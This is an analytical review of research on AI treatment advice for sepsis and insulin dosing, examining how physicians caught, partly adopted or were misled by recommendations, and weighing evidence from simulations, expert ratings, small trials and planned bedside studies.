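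*Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* reports that recent trials favour neither giving fluid liberally nor restricting it in the early stages of sepsis. For one patient, a man with pneumonia and very low blood pressure, the safe version recommended 900 millilitres of fluid an hour and no vasopressor. The researchers accept in their notes that a doctor might reasonably start both at once, so a physician who wanted the vasopressor immediately had a sound reason to stop this "safe" recommendation.

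The question may also have encouraged physicians to refuse, because it asked them to imagine a machine giving the drugs automatically. Some may have wanted to keep control of a dose they would have willingly ordered themselves. The 29% therefore includes both oversensitive alarms and defensible preferences, and the study can't separate them.

### Would physicians catch subtler errors?

The unsafe doses were deliberately extreme. Festor and colleagues accept that this may have inflated the share that physicians stopped, and Nagendran and colleagues expect different results for borderline doses. Other studies suggest that the share could be much lower when errors are less obvious. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share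 of correct readings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. A misjudged mammogram is harder to spot than a massive overdose, which would explain the contrast with the simulated ward. A difference in how often errors occurred is unlikely to explain it, because the suggestions were wrong in 12 of the 40 test cases, close to the one in three on the ward.

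The sepsis physicians had the advantage of choosing their own dose before they saw the AI's, but answering first does not always protect people from wrong advice. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered dermatology questions and then saw answers from a language model that cited its sources. The physicians' overall accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But when a physician had been right and the model was wrong, the physician kept the right answer only 64.6% of the time. Physicians kept it in 23 of 25 cases (92%) when none of the sources seemed to support the model's answer, but in only 8 of 23 (34.8%) when at least one did. The samples are small, but the results suggest that a dangerous dose with a convincing justification would be harder to reject than the unsafe doses on the simulated ward,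 where the explanations did not specifically justify them.

Outside medicine, *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found a similar weakness in 36 people supervising an AI agent on programming tasks. They were often highly confident while missing defects that caused no visible failure, partly because they ran generic checks that could not have revealed those defects. A vasopressor overdose is closer to a visible failure, since an intensive care doctor will recognise the dose as abnormal without further tests.

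Errors may also become harder to catch as they become rarer. In *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, people searched images for a target letter using boxes drawn by a mock AI system. The more accurate the boxes were, the more often people accepted one that surrounded the wrong letter. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* warns of the same problem with software that checks prescriptions. The table above assumes that physicians would still stop 83% of unsafe doses when only 2% or 5% of doses are unsafe, and that rate may be too high. With less reason for suspicion, physicians might also stop fewer safe doses, so the net effect on the last column is hard to predict.

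Festor and colleagues propose better training, including a short briefing on the technology's benefits, limits and legal position, but training alone may not be enough. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarises a randomized trial of 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who could consult suggestions containing deliberate errors still scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those who could consult error-free suggestions.

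### Invented advice and clinicians' labels

The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves, so the 83% measures how physicians reacted to a particular set of obvious mistakes. A learned policy makes different mistakes, such as the high doses that the AI Clinician's method recommended based on six survivors, and some of these would look ordinary on a screen. The first experiment used the AI Clinician's real recommendations, but it measured only how far doctors moved towards them, and nobody could say whether the patients would have done better as a result.

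Clinicians also decided which doses counted as unsafe. When the researchers tried the cases on other doctors from Imperial's critical care research group, these doctors agreed with 93% of the labels. A physician who stopped an unsafe dose was therefore agreeing with other clinicians that it was dangerous. Relying on clinicians' judgement is a minor problem for extreme overdoses, because basic physiology supports that judgement. As with the consultants' scores, it matters more for a policy meant to improve on ordinary care, a difficulty that Festor and colleagues call the "mysterious oracle dilemma".

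Both experiments used convenience samples, meaning doctors who were available and willing to take part. The simulated-ward study recruited its physicians partly by advertising within one London hospital trust, and 21% of them had some experience of AI research. They assessed one patient at a time, without the usual interruptions, and made a single decision about each. On a real ward, tired doctors watching several patients might catch fewer unsafe doses, but they could also examine the patient, talk to colleagues and correct a dose an hour later.

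## How clinicians used sepsis recommendations in studies of 24 and 228 participants

Physicians in the simulated ward sometimes stopped a recommended dose and still moved their own prescription towards it. Two American studies examined more closely how advice affects a decision. In the first, in 2023, clinicians thought aloud while making treatment decisions for recorded sepsis cases. When the advice influenced these 24 clinicians, they more often followed part of it than all of it. In the second, from October 2026, 228 physicians made much better choices than the program that advised them, but it is less clear that they chose better than they would have without its advice.

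### Thinking aloud over four patients

For *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, the researchers rebuilt the AI Clinician from a newer edition of the Boston records, with 18,143 patients. The participants were 15 senior physicians, three doctors in specialist training and six advanced practice providers, who also make treatment decisions in intensive care. The screen showed charts of the patient's vital signs, laboratory results and past treatments, with abnormal values in red.

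Each participant treated four patients. They received no advice for the first and a written recommendation for the second. For the third, a chart also showed the five measurements that contributed most to placing the patient in a group of similar patients. For the fourth, a different chart ranked five possible treatments and showed how often doctors had chosen each. Participants decided whether to increase, reduce or maintain the fluid and the vasopressor, then answered questions on 7-point scales.

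The clinicians rated the advice 0.83 points more useful with the chart of measurements than with words alone, and thought it helped their confidence more. But their confidence in their own decisions did not differ significantly between conditions, and neither chart made them agree with the program more often. Their decisions matched its advice about 42% of the time in all three conditions with advice and 33% of the time when they could not see it, a difference of two decisions out of the 24 in each condition. They all saw the conditions in the same order, so practice may explain some of the change in ratings.

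### Following part of the advice

The researchers analysed 12.6 hours of recordings and sorted the participants into four groups by how the advice had affected them. The table covers the 72 decisions made with advice. The last column gives the number left after subtracting decisions that the advice did not affect and those that followed it completely.

| Group | Participants | Not affected | Followed completely | Followed in part |
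|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore | 7 | 21 | 0 | 0 |
| Negotiate | 12 | 18 | 6 | 12 |
| Consider | 3 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Trust | 2 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 24 | 45 | 12 | 15 |

Half the participants negotiated, meaning they accepted parts of a recommendation and changed or postponed others. One doctor agreed that a patient might need a vasopressor but wanted to give fluid first and add the drug within a couple of hours if the fluid didn't work. Another accepted advice to start a vasopressor, then noticed that the patient had received no fluid and decided to give some as well. A third already agreed with the general plan and was happy to let the program set the amount of fluid. Negotiators rated the advice 4.6 out of 7 for usefulness, while everyone else rated it 2.8.

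The groups are tentative because each participant made only three decisions with advice. Someone in the Ignore group might have followed a fourth recommendation. Thinking aloud also reveals only the influences that people notice and mention. Some participants in the Ignore group said the advice had made them doubt a decision they did not change.

### What an acceptance rate counts

Many studies record only whether a clinician accepted the advice. By that measure, about 30 of the 72 decisions matched the program's recommendation, but participants had changed their minds to follow it completely in only 12. They would probably have made many of the other matching choices anyway. For two of the four patients, the program recommended exactly what most senior physicians chose without advice.

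Partial influence also counts as rejection in an acceptance rate. The doctor who planned to add a vasopressor later would count as having refused it, although the advice may have led the doctor to plan it sooner. The 2023 study's answer options had the same problem, because participants could not enter "fluid now, vasopressor in two hours if needed". The researchers knew of such plans only because participants described them aloud.

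Advice seems to have moved participants away from the usual treatment without bringing them all the way to the program's. They agreed with the senior physicians' majority choice 63% of the time without advice and 50% of the time with it. Of the 36 advised decisions that departed from the majority, only six matched the program. The 63% is somewhat inflated because the researchers worked out the majority choice from the same unadvised decisions.

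Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025), in *Over-Relying on Reliance*, argue more broadly against measuring only trust and acceptance. They point out that even a wrong diagnosis from an AI system might prompt a doctor to order a useful test, and that an experiment would miss this if doctors could respond only with a diagnosis. They want researchers to let clinicians respond as they would at work. The results would be more realistic but harder to score, because researchers would have to decide how much credit to give a clinician who follows only part of a recommendation.

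### Weaker advice for complex patients

The program in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* works more simply than the AI Clinician. It finds the 100 most similar cases in the records, groups them by treatment and recommends the treatment with the lowest in-hospital death rate. Each of the 12 possible treatments combines one of four fluid choices (none, up to a litre, more than a litre, or drugs that remove fluid) with zero, one or several vasopressors.

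Splitting 100 cases among as many as 12 treatments leaves few examples of each, so a treatment's low death rate may be luck. Luck may also explain the AI Clinician's six survivors. Doctors also withdraw treatment from patients who are recovering, which can make withdrawal look safer than it is. The paper's sample recommendation is to stop fluids and wean the patient off all vasopressors.

The researchers used weighted importance sampling to compare the program with the original doctors on 6,928 patients. Survival scored 15 points and death −15, with small adjustments for changes in illness severity. They repeated the comparison for four overlapping groups of complex patients.

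| Patients | Program's advantage over doctors (95% interval) | Change in advantage relative to other patients |
|---|---|---|
| All | +2.97 (1.22 to 4.61) | |
| Plausible treatments differ widely | −1.43 (−4.21 to 1.83) | −4.83 (p = 0.026) |
| Abnormal results in many body systems | −2.98 (−6.24 to 1.38) | −6.00 (p = 0.026) |
| Many plausible treatments | −1.70 (−4.97 to 3.72) | −4.78 (p = 0.09) |
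| Severe organ failure | +2.37 (−1.28 to 5.37) | −0.14 (p = 0.94) |

The program's advantage shrank significantly in two of the four groups, but it was not significantly worse than the doctors in any group, since all four intervals include zero. Severe illness alone made almost no difference, which suggests that conflicting signs reduced the program's advantage. These estimates have the usual weaknesses of importance sampling, but they gave the researchers a reason to test complex cases with real doctors.

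### How five experts defined the best treatment

The experiment used six complex cases from the records. One was a 64-year-old woman with pneumonia whose blood pressure was falling even though she was already on a vasopressor. The 228 physicians, most of them at university hospitals, each treated four of the patients and could choose to treat the other two. For each patient, they chose among 14 to 16 treatments, including conditional plans such as giving fluid and starting a vasopressor only if the fluid failed.

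Five critical care physicians with 15 to 22 years' experience had already scored every option from 1 (most likely to harm the patient) to 7 (most likely to help), without seeing the program's advice. The researchers used the median score unless the experts' scores for an option differed by more than three points. In those cases, 28 of the 88 options, the experts discussed the option and agreed on a score.

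A decision counted as optimal if it had the highest score available for that patient. Between one and four treatments qualified in each case, and the highest score was sometimes only 5. "Optimal" therefore refers to the experts' preference among the available choices, not to the treatment with the best chance of keeping the patient alive, which nobody knows. As with the consultants' doses in the 2020 study, a program that found a better treatment than the experts did would score lower for choosing it.

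### Whether the advice helped

The researchers randomly assigned each physician to one of three forms of advice: a single recommended treatment, two or three options to consider, or one to three options to avoid. Each physician also treated one randomly chosen patient without advice, and these 225 decisions served as the comparison in place of a separate control group.

| Advice | Optimal decisions | Optimal if physicians had always followed the advice |
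|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | |
| Recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

The paper's abstract compares 56.3% for physicians given the program's advice to 31.8% for the program alone, and concludes that physicians overcame poor advice. They did, but they could have done so by ignoring it. The 31.8% is consistent with a recommendation that was optimal for two of the six patients. Physicians without the advice reached 47.1%, already 15 percentage points above the program. Only the remaining nine points, from 47.1% to 56.3%, could be a benefit of the advice.

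That nine-point difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons (odds ratio 1.69, p = 0.077). The researchers had preregistered a different measure, based on the full scores from 1 to 7, but replaced it with the share of optimal decisions because that was easier to interpret. The evidence on the original measure was even weaker (odds ratio 1.22, 95% interval 0.89 to 1.67). An additional analysis did find a significant benefit when it counted all "good enough" treatments and adjusted for the quality of the advice. It is plausible that weak advice helped these physicians, but the experiment does not establish that it did.

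There is better evidence that the form of the advice matters. Physicians shown a single recommendation made the optimal choice more often than those shown options to avoid (p = 0.002, or p = 0.049 on the registered measure). Part of the gap arises because physicians shown options to avoid did slightly, but not significantly, worse than unaided physicians. They sometimes avoided a good treatment because the program listed it as one to avoid. Physicians shown a single recommendation did not do significantly better than those shown options to consider, so the result does not show that all less prescriptive advice is worse.

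Physicians' ratings would not have revealed any of this. They found the three forms of advice about equally usable (p = 0.275).

### Small changes to bad advice

The researchers also measured how far each choice was from the recommendation on a grid of fluid and vasopressor options. They called a choice adjacent if it matched the recommendation for one treatment and was a single step away for the other.

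| | Exactly as recommended | Adjacent | Further away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without advice | 8.0% | 33.3% | 58.7% |
| With a recommended treatment | 26.8% | 33.2% | 40.0% |

The overall share of adjacent choices looks unchanged because it averages two opposite changes. When the advice was good, adjacent choices fell from 48.7% to 21.3%, apparently because physicians who would have chosen something close chose the recommendation itself. When the advice was poor, adjacent choices rose from 25.5% to 38.8%. The rise alone was not significant (p = 0.09), but the difference between the two changes was.

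For the woman with pneumonia, adding a vasopressor but no fluid, a plan close to the program's, became 18 percentage points more common. For another patient, a plan to give a vasopressor depending on how the patient responded to fluid became 24 points more common. The program could not recommend conditional plans, so physicians who chose one had added the condition themselves.

When the program's recommendation was poor, the treatments next to it on the grid were optimal far more often than those further away. This helps explain how physicians could move towards a bad recommendation and still choose well, but it depends on the patient cases used. If the experts had preferred treatments at the other end of the grid, moving one step towards the program would have made decisions worse. The researchers also added this analysis after collecting the data.

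They suggest that surprising advice made physicians reassess the patient. Seven participants wrote that it had, including five who had received a single recommendation. One of the seven felt as if "someone else was watching over me judging my decision". If this is how the advice worked, a message asking physicians to think again might have worked as well, but the experiment did not include one.

### What clinicians said would help

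In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman, Mason and colleagues (2026) asked what kinds of information clinicians would find useful. They followed six intensive care teams on their morning rounds, then had 25 doctors in specialist training think aloud about four complex patients while using different displays from the same program.

Clinicians saw little use, except as confirmation, for advice on decisions that protocols already settle, such as giving antibiotics at the first suspicion of sepsis. They were more interested in help with judgements such as how much fluid to give or when to withdraw several treatments at once. Five clinicians in *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* made a similar distinction. Clinicians therefore most want help with the kind of patient for whom the October 2026 study found the advice weakest.

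Many of the doctors preferred seeing outcomes among identifiable groups of similar patients, which one called "true data", to getting a bare recommendation. They also wanted the program to leave out options that no reasonable doctor would consider, and to flag unusual features of a case after they had formed their own impression. Some wanted predictions about the next practical problem, such as whether the patient could come off vasopressors, instead of the risk of death.

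Patient records may not contain the evidence clinicians want. Park, Sivaraman and Perer (2024), in *How Consistent Are Clinicians?*, trained models on 33,779 patients to predict how severe a patient's illness would become over the next 6 to 18 hours. Adding the doses each patient received barely improved the predictions. Doctors may vary their doses too little for the effects to show, although the models may also have failed to use the dose data.

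Eleven of the 24 participants in the 2023 study said they would examine the patient before deciding, for example by raising the patient's legs or using ultrasound to see whether more fluid would help. The program did not have the results of such examinations. Participants also found some of its doses absurd, and one described 75 millilitres of fluid over four hours as "like sprinkling water on her".

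Clinicians' requests only partly show what influences their decisions. Every display for one patient, a man with too much fluid in his body, mentioned drugs to remove it. Of the 19 doctors who saw a display, 12 considered these drugs and nine prescribed them. Only one of the six doctors without a display considered them. The groups are small, but the result suggests that just showing an option on the screen can change a decision.

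### The policy alone and the policy in use

Off-policy evaluation and expert ratings of recommendations both assess a policy as if someone would follow its advice exactly. *Evaluating AI-based comprehensive clinical decision support for sepsis and ARDS* (2025) proposes one such assessment, a "Clinician Turing Test" in which clinicians judge an AI system's treatment plans before any hospital uses the system. This test can screen out bad advice with little effort, but it doesn't show what doctors will do with the remaining advice.

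*The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (2022) describes the policy in use as a mixture of the recommended policy and the decision maker's usual one. In its simplest form, the mixture is

$$\pi_{\text{use}} = \theta\,\pi_{\text{alg}} + (1-\theta)\,\pi_{\text{base}}$$

where $\pi_{\text{alg}}$ is the program's policy, $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is what doctors do without it, and $\theta$ is the share of decisions in which they adopt the advice.

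The October 2026 results allow a rough check. Physicians chose the exact recommendation 8.0% of the time without seeing it and 26.8% of the time when they saw it, which implies that $\theta$, the share of cases in which they adopted the advice, is about 0.20. If they had adopted it at random and otherwise chosen as usual, about 44% of their decisions would have been optimal (0.20 × 31.8% + 0.80 × 47.1%), but 56.3% were. The experiment is therefore better evidence that physicians used the advice selectively, or thought harder because of it, than that the advice itself was better than their unaided decisions.

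*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) proposes comparing people alone, people with AI and AI alone by randomizing which cases come with a recommendation. The October 2026 study similarly withheld advice for one patient per physician. Of the three, physicians with the program's single recommendation received the highest scores from the experts and the program alone received the lowest, although the lead of those physicians over unaided ones is uncertain.

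The result of using a policy can change with the form of the advice, as it did here, and with doctors' habits. Some participants in the 2023 study expected to trust a program more after seeing credible evidence that it improved outcomes. If the physicians in the larger study had trusted their program enough to follow every recommendation, their share of optimal decisions would have dropped to 31.8%.

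## From expert ratings to patients in insulin dosing and bedside sepsis studies

The five experts in the October 2026 study scored treatments for past patients, so nobody could check their scores against what the treatments would have done. Researchers in Shanghai tested an RL system for insulin dosing with both expert ratings and patients. Specialists rated its plans above those of less experienced doctors, and 16 patients treated on its advice then had lower blood glucose within five days. But the trial had no control group, and the improvement was about what the researchers expected from doctors alone. For sepsis, the AI Clinician's developers planned two hospital studies but do not appear to have published results from either.

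### Where small clinical studies fit

DECIDE-AI, published in 2022, is a guideline for reporting the first small studies in which clinicians use an AI system with real patients. Such studies come after tests on past records and before large randomized trials. They aim to find out whether the system works in a hospital, whether it is safe and how people use it. The guideline is a checklist of what researchers should report, such as who the users were and what errors occurred. It doesn't set a performance standard for the system, so a study can follow the guideline and still find that the system doesn't help.

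On this scheme, expert ratings of plans for past patients are still preparation, and so is shadow mode, in which a system runs on live data but the staff treating the patient never see its output. Early clinical evaluation begins once the advice can change a patient's care.

### Specialists rate the insulin plans

Too little insulin leaves a diabetic patient's blood glucose high, and too much can push it dangerously low. In *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) describe RL-DITR, an insulin-dosing system they developed from the records of 12,981 hospital patients with type 2 diabetes. One part simulates how a patient's glucose will respond to insulin. The other part, the policy, learns partly by trying doses in this simulation and partly by imitating doctors' doses. The simulation is fairly rough, since its predictions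 were off by 2.1 mmol/L on average in the main test and the system's target range is only 3.9 to 10.0 mmol/L.

Each glucose reading produces a reward between −1 and 1. The reward is highest at about 6.2 mmol/L, falls to zero at 10, and is −1 below 3.9 or above about 12. (These figures assume the correct placement of a misplaced bracket in the printed formula, which would otherwise make every reward −1.) The result of a dose therefore appears within hours, whereas the AI Clinician's reward depended on whether a patient was alive 90 days later.

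Wang and colleagues first compared the system with 15 doctors on 226 insulin doses for 40 past patients. Three diabetes specialists, each with at least 15 years' experience, agreed on a reference dose for each decision. They also judged the plans without knowing who or what had produced them.

| Source of the doses | Average difference from the specialists' dose, in units of insulin |
|---|---|
| Junior doctors (1–3 years' experience) | 1.46 |
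| Intermediate doctors (4–7 years) | 1.27 |
| RL-DITR | 1.18 |
| Senior doctors (8–20 years) | 0.95 |

The specialists rated the plans in much the same order. They scored each plan from 1 to 5 for controlling high glucose and for avoiding low glucose, and said whether it was acceptable. On all three questions, RL-DITR's plans rated higher than those of the junior and intermediate doctors and slightly lower than those of the senior doctors.

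The system's lead over the intermediate doctors is only 0.09 units, no larger than the ±0.09 uncertainty the paper reports for the system's own average. The two kinds of result are also not independent, because the same three specialists set the reference doses and judged the plans. They worked at Zhongshan Hospital, one of the two hospitals that supplied the training records. A policy could therefore score well by copying the habits of doctors there, whether or not those habits were best for patients.

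The second comparison avoided part of this problem by using 40 cases from a hospital that had supplied no training data. The specialists saw the system's plan and the treating doctor's plan side by side, again without knowing which was which, and chose the system's 64.2% of the time. When they repeated the review at least two weeks later, they chose it 65.8% of the time. These percentages match 77 and 79 choices out of 120, the total for three specialists each judging 40 cases. If all 120 choices were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the first percentage would be about 56% to 73%. If the specialists always agreed, there would be only 40 independent choices, and the interval would widen to 49% to 79%.

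When the specialists scored the plans for acceptability, effectiveness and safety instead of choosing between them, the two sources scored about the same. The specialists may have had a real but slight preference for the system's plans, which a forced choice turned into a lead of almost two to one. Side-by-side choices had magnified some differences between chatbots in the same way. The similar result on the second occasion is reassuring, but it doesn't show that each specialist made the same choice in the same case, and specialists who choose consistently can still be wrong about what would happen to the patient.

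### Doctors adopt more plans the second time

Wang and colleagues then connected the system to the software that doctors at Zhongshan Hospital used to order treatment. Three doctors reviewed 40 plans for 20 current patients, this time knowing that the plans came from an AI system. At first, they found about 70% of the plans acceptable but adopted fewer. After working with the system for at least two weeks, they reviewed plans again and adopted 77.5%. The paper reports this as an increase of 31.25%, so the original adoption rate was about 46% if the increase is in percentage points, or 59% if it is relative.

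On either reading, doctors initially declined to use some plans they considered acceptable, so an acceptability rating would have overestimated how often they followed the advice.

Wang and colleagues interpret the increase as growing trust. The paper describes the second round as the same review, so the doctors had presumably become more willing to use the same 40 plans. DECIDE-AI encourages researchers to report this kind of learning curve, since an adoption rate depends on when they measure it. The doctors may have learned that the system was reliable, or they may just have got used to it, and a review of 40 plans by three doctors cannot show which.

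### Sixteen patients and no control group

The trial ran from June to October 2022. Sixteen patients admitted to hospital for glucose control received insulin on the system's advice for up to five days. A doctor confirmed or rejected the doses twice a day and adopted 90.2% of them. Average glucose from finger-prick tests fell from 11.1 mmol/L in the first 24 hours to 8.6 in the last 24. Time in the target range, measured by a wearable sensor, rose from 61.4% to 85.5%, while time below the range stayed almost the same, at 1.2% and 1.3%.

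These are measurements from patients, which are not available for any of the sepsis policies described so far. But the trial had no comparison group, so it cannot show how much of the improvement was due to the system. The patients entered hospital because their glucose was poorly controlled, ate standard hospital meals and had their insulin adjusted every day. Most would probably also have improved if a doctor had chosen the doses. Some would have improved by chance, because patients who enter a study when their readings are unusually high tend to have lower readings later. The patients did not know that an AI system was involved, but this blinding is of limited use without a comparison group.

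The paper allows a rough comparison with ordinary care. To decide how many patients they needed, Wang and colleagues used earlier studies and their hospital's own data to estimate how far glucose falls when clinicians adjust the insulin. They expected a drop of 2.5 mmol/L from a starting level of 11. With the system's advice, it fell by 2.5 from 11.1. This is consistent with the system doing as well as ordinary doctors, but gives no reason to think it does better.

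No patient had a severe episode of low glucose, but with 16 patients this is weak evidence of safety. Even if the true risk were 17% per patient, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing no episodes (0.83^16 ≈ 0.05). The trial does show that the system could read live hospital data and recommend doses that doctors were willing to use, which is the purpose of an early study as DECIDE-AI defines it. Wang and colleagues cite DECIDE-AI to support testing in stages, but they attached the CONSORT-AI checklist, which is meant for randomized trials. They call for a large randomized trial to establish whether patients benefit.

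### A randomized trial of a related system

No later trial of RL-DITR appears to have been published, but many of the same researchers have tested another insulin system, iNCDSS, in a randomized trial. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023) explain in *Real-time artificial intelligence assisted insulin dosage titration system for glucose control* that iNCDSS uses XGBoost, which learns to predict doses from past examples. It does not use RL, so the trial does not test the policy that the three specialists rated. The trial is still useful here because it followed an earlier trial of iNCDSS that had no control group.

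In *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control*, Ying, Fan and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 149 patients at three hospitals to iNCDSS or to one of three senior doctors, each with more than ten years in the specialty.

| | RL-DITR | iNCDSS, first trial | iNCDSS, randomized trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 16 | 23 | 149 |
| Length | 5 days | 7 days | 5 days |
| Compared with | Same patients' first day | Same patients' first day | Senior doctors' patients |
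| Main result | Glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L | Glucose fell from 11.3 to 7.9 mmol/L | In range 76.4% of the time, against 73.6% |
| Recommendations followed | 90.2% | 97.8% | 98.9% |

In its first trial, iNCDSS seemed to lower glucose by 3.4 mmol/L over a week. In the randomized trial, patients on iNCDSS had an average sensor reading only 0.25 mmol/L lower than the senior doctors' patients, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Although the first figure is a change over time and the second is a difference between groups, the second suggests that senior doctors could have achieved most of the first trial's improvement without the program.

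Ying and colleagues designed the randomized trial to show that iNCDSS was not meaningfully worse than the doctors. They decided in advance that it would pass if they could rule out a loss of more than six percentage points of time in range, or about 86 minutes a day. The estimated difference was 2.7 points in favour of iNCDSS, with a 95% interval from −2.7 to 8.0. The lower end of that interval is a loss of about 39 minutes a day, so iNCDSS passed. Because the interval includes zero, the trial does not show that iNCDSS is better.

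Matching senior specialists would still be valuable in a hospital that has none. The doctors who used iNCDSS followed 752 of its 760 recommendations, so the trial comes close to testing the program alone, unlike the sepsis studies in which physicians combined a program's advice with their own judgement. The trial also supports an earlier comparison on past records, in which iNCDSS matched senior physicians. Researchers can check few such comparisons against a randomized trial. However, this evidence covers one system, in a specialty where doctors can see within a day whether a dose worked. Both trials also lasted days, so they measured glucose and not the long-term complications that treatment is supposed to prevent.

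Doctors rated their satisfaction with RL-DITR at 4.14 out of 5 overall and 4.0 for effectiveness, and with iNCDSS at 4.1 and 4.0 on the same measures. These ratings could not have shown what happened in the control group. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, an October 2026 review of randomized trials, cautions that "AI-assisted" covers a range of computational methods. The success of iNCDSS is therefore not evidence for RL in particular.

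### The AI Clinician in shadow mode

The AI Clinician's developers similarly planned to move from records to patients. Imperial College London's *Passive Evaluation in Operational Environment of the AI Clinician Decision Support System*, the registry entry for the first hospital study (XP1), describes a plan to run the program in shadow mode on data from 15 intensive care patients at two London hospital trusts. In the second study, according to Imperial College London's registry entry *AI Clinician XP2*, off-duty intensive care doctors saw the data in batches with the patients' identities concealed.

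Each doctor was to enter a dose of fluid and a dose of vasopressor, see the AI Clinician's doses, and then enter their own again. They would also label the program's dose "certainly too low", "possibly too low", "likely appropriate", "possibly too high" or "certainly too high". The first entry records the doctor's independent choice, and the second shows whether the recommendation influenced it. The labels show how the doctor judged the recommendation and, unlike the consultants' scores in the 2020 study, the direction of any disagreement.

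XP1 could not have shown whether the program's doses were better for patients, because no patient would receive them. The researchers planned to record organ function and deaths, but these would result from the treatment the doctors on duty chose.

HDR UK, which lists research projects that use British health data, describes a parallel plan to check the AI Clinician against Imperial's records and retrain it on them. One proposed check was whether past patients did better when their dose matched its recommendation. A useless policy can also pass that test, as the comparison with random doses showed.

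### Three questions at the bedside

In XP2, the program was to run in real time on computers at the bedside in four intensive care units. The registry entry gives a target of 64 participants. Each time doctors used the program, they would answer three questions:

- Does the suggested dose appear appropriate, too high or too low?
- Will you modify your prescription because of it?
- Would you intervene if a machine were about to give this dose automatically?

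The answers would separate doctors who merely preferred another dose from those who considered the suggested one unsafe, which a simple acceptance rate does not do. Physicians answered the third question on the simulated ward, so the researchers could have compared how often doctors stop a dose in a simulation and with a real patient.

The second question needs only a yes or no, so the answer does not record how much the prescription changed. A doctor who added 10 millilitres of fluid and one who copied the whole recommendation would both answer yes. XP1 was to record the doctor's dose before and after the advice, but the outcomes listed for XP2 include only the doses that patients received.

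XP2 is the sepsis study closest to what DECIDE-AI covers, because the program's advice could affect care. Its planned measurements suit that kind of study and include delays, crashes, missing data, how often doctors used the program, and interviews with two participants. The researchers also intended to record deaths in hospital and organ function for up to 48 hours, but without a control group they could at most use these figures to spot signs of a serious problem. Imperial described the study as preparation for a large randomized trial.

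### No published results

XP2 was due to run from February to June 2023. Syfrah (2023), a website that republishes trial registrations, lists XP2's status as unknown, with no update since February 2023. XP1's registry entry still lists it as recruiting, although the XP2 entry refers to XP1 in the past tense. In Imperial College London's *AI Clinician XP1*, a summary for Britain's Health Research Authority, the team said it planned to publish in peer-reviewed journals, but no results from either study appear to be public.

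The AI Clinician still has no published test on current patients, eight years after its developers estimated that its choices were better than doctors'. The missing results are not evidence that it failed, because the studies may have run into problems with data, staff or funding, or the papers may be late. Most AI models in intensive care are also still at the development or validation stage, according to *From Protocols to Phenotypes*, a September 2026 review.

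A trial measuring survival would also need far more patients than the insulin trials. According to an estimate in the XP1 entry, the AI Clinician could reduce deaths by a tenth. The entry also puts sepsis deaths in Britain at 48,000 among 250,000 patients a year, or 19.2%. A randomized trial would need roughly 12,700 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 19.2% to 17.3%. The number would be lower in intensive care, where more patients die, but still in the thousands. Ying and colleagues needed only 142 patients, because glucose responds within days and varies less between patients than survival does.

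Survival may not be the right measure for every patient. Komorowski, Rincon and colleagues (2026) argue in *Improving sepsis care with Artificial Intelligence. What would Illich say?* that sepsis is sometimes the natural end of a long illness, and that current AI models cannot tell these cases from reversible ones. Komorowski led the development of the AI Clinician, whose model predicted that the man with lung cancer would survive. For a patient like him, comfort might be a better goal than a few more days in intensive care, but a trial that counted only deaths would not measure comfort.

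### The Clinician Turing Test

The Clinician Turing Test takes its name from Alan Turing's proposal to judge a machine by whether people can tell it from a human. The protocol *Evaluating AI-based comprehensive clinical decision support for sepsis and ARDS* describes how an American team will test AVA, a program that recommends treatment for patients on ventilators who have both sepsis and acute respiratory distress syndrome (ARDS), a severe form of lung failure.

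In the planned study, 350 critical care clinicians from six American hospitals will each read nine case descriptions. Each case will come with either AVA's treatment plan or the one the patient's doctors carried out, chosen at random. The clinicians will guess which plan they were shown, say how confident they are in that guess, and rate the plan's safety and appropriateness.

If clinicians cannot tell the plans apart, they should be right about half the time. A small study could produce a result near 50% by luck, so the team will use an equivalence test, which requires the whole confidence interval to lie within a set distance of 50%. With 350 clinicians each judging nine cases, there would be 3,150 guesses. That many independent guesses would give an interval of about ±2 percentage points, but these are not independent because every clinician judges the same patients, which the team's statistical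 model allows for. Nine patients are still a small sample of the situations that AVA would face, however many clinicians take part.

The team believes that passing would be a "strong preclinical signal of safety and appropriateness". That seems too generous, because the test is insensitive to rare mistakes. Suppose one in 20 of AVA's plans is dangerous, and clinicians recognise every dangerous plan as AVA's but guess about every other plan. They would correctly identify 52.5% of AVA's plans and 50% of the doctors' plans, or 51.25% overall. AVA would pass unless the permitted distance from 50% were very small.

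A program can also pass by copying doctors' mistakes, because the doctors' plans in the test are what they actually did, and some may have been poor. Passing would show that AVA's plans look like normal practice to other clinicians, but not that normal practice was right for these patients or that AVA could improve on it.

Failing the test would be equally ambiguous, because clinicians might recognise AVA's plans by their danger, by their closer adherence to guidelines than busy doctors manage, or by odd wording or numbers. The ratings of safety and appropriateness could help explain a failure, and may be more informative than the guesses. Because the plan each clinician sees is chosen at random, lower average safety ratings for AVA's plans would be a clear warning. But clinicians who are trying to spot the AI may mark down any plan they suspect is AVA's, so it would be better to collect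 the ratings before telling clinicians that some plans come from a program.

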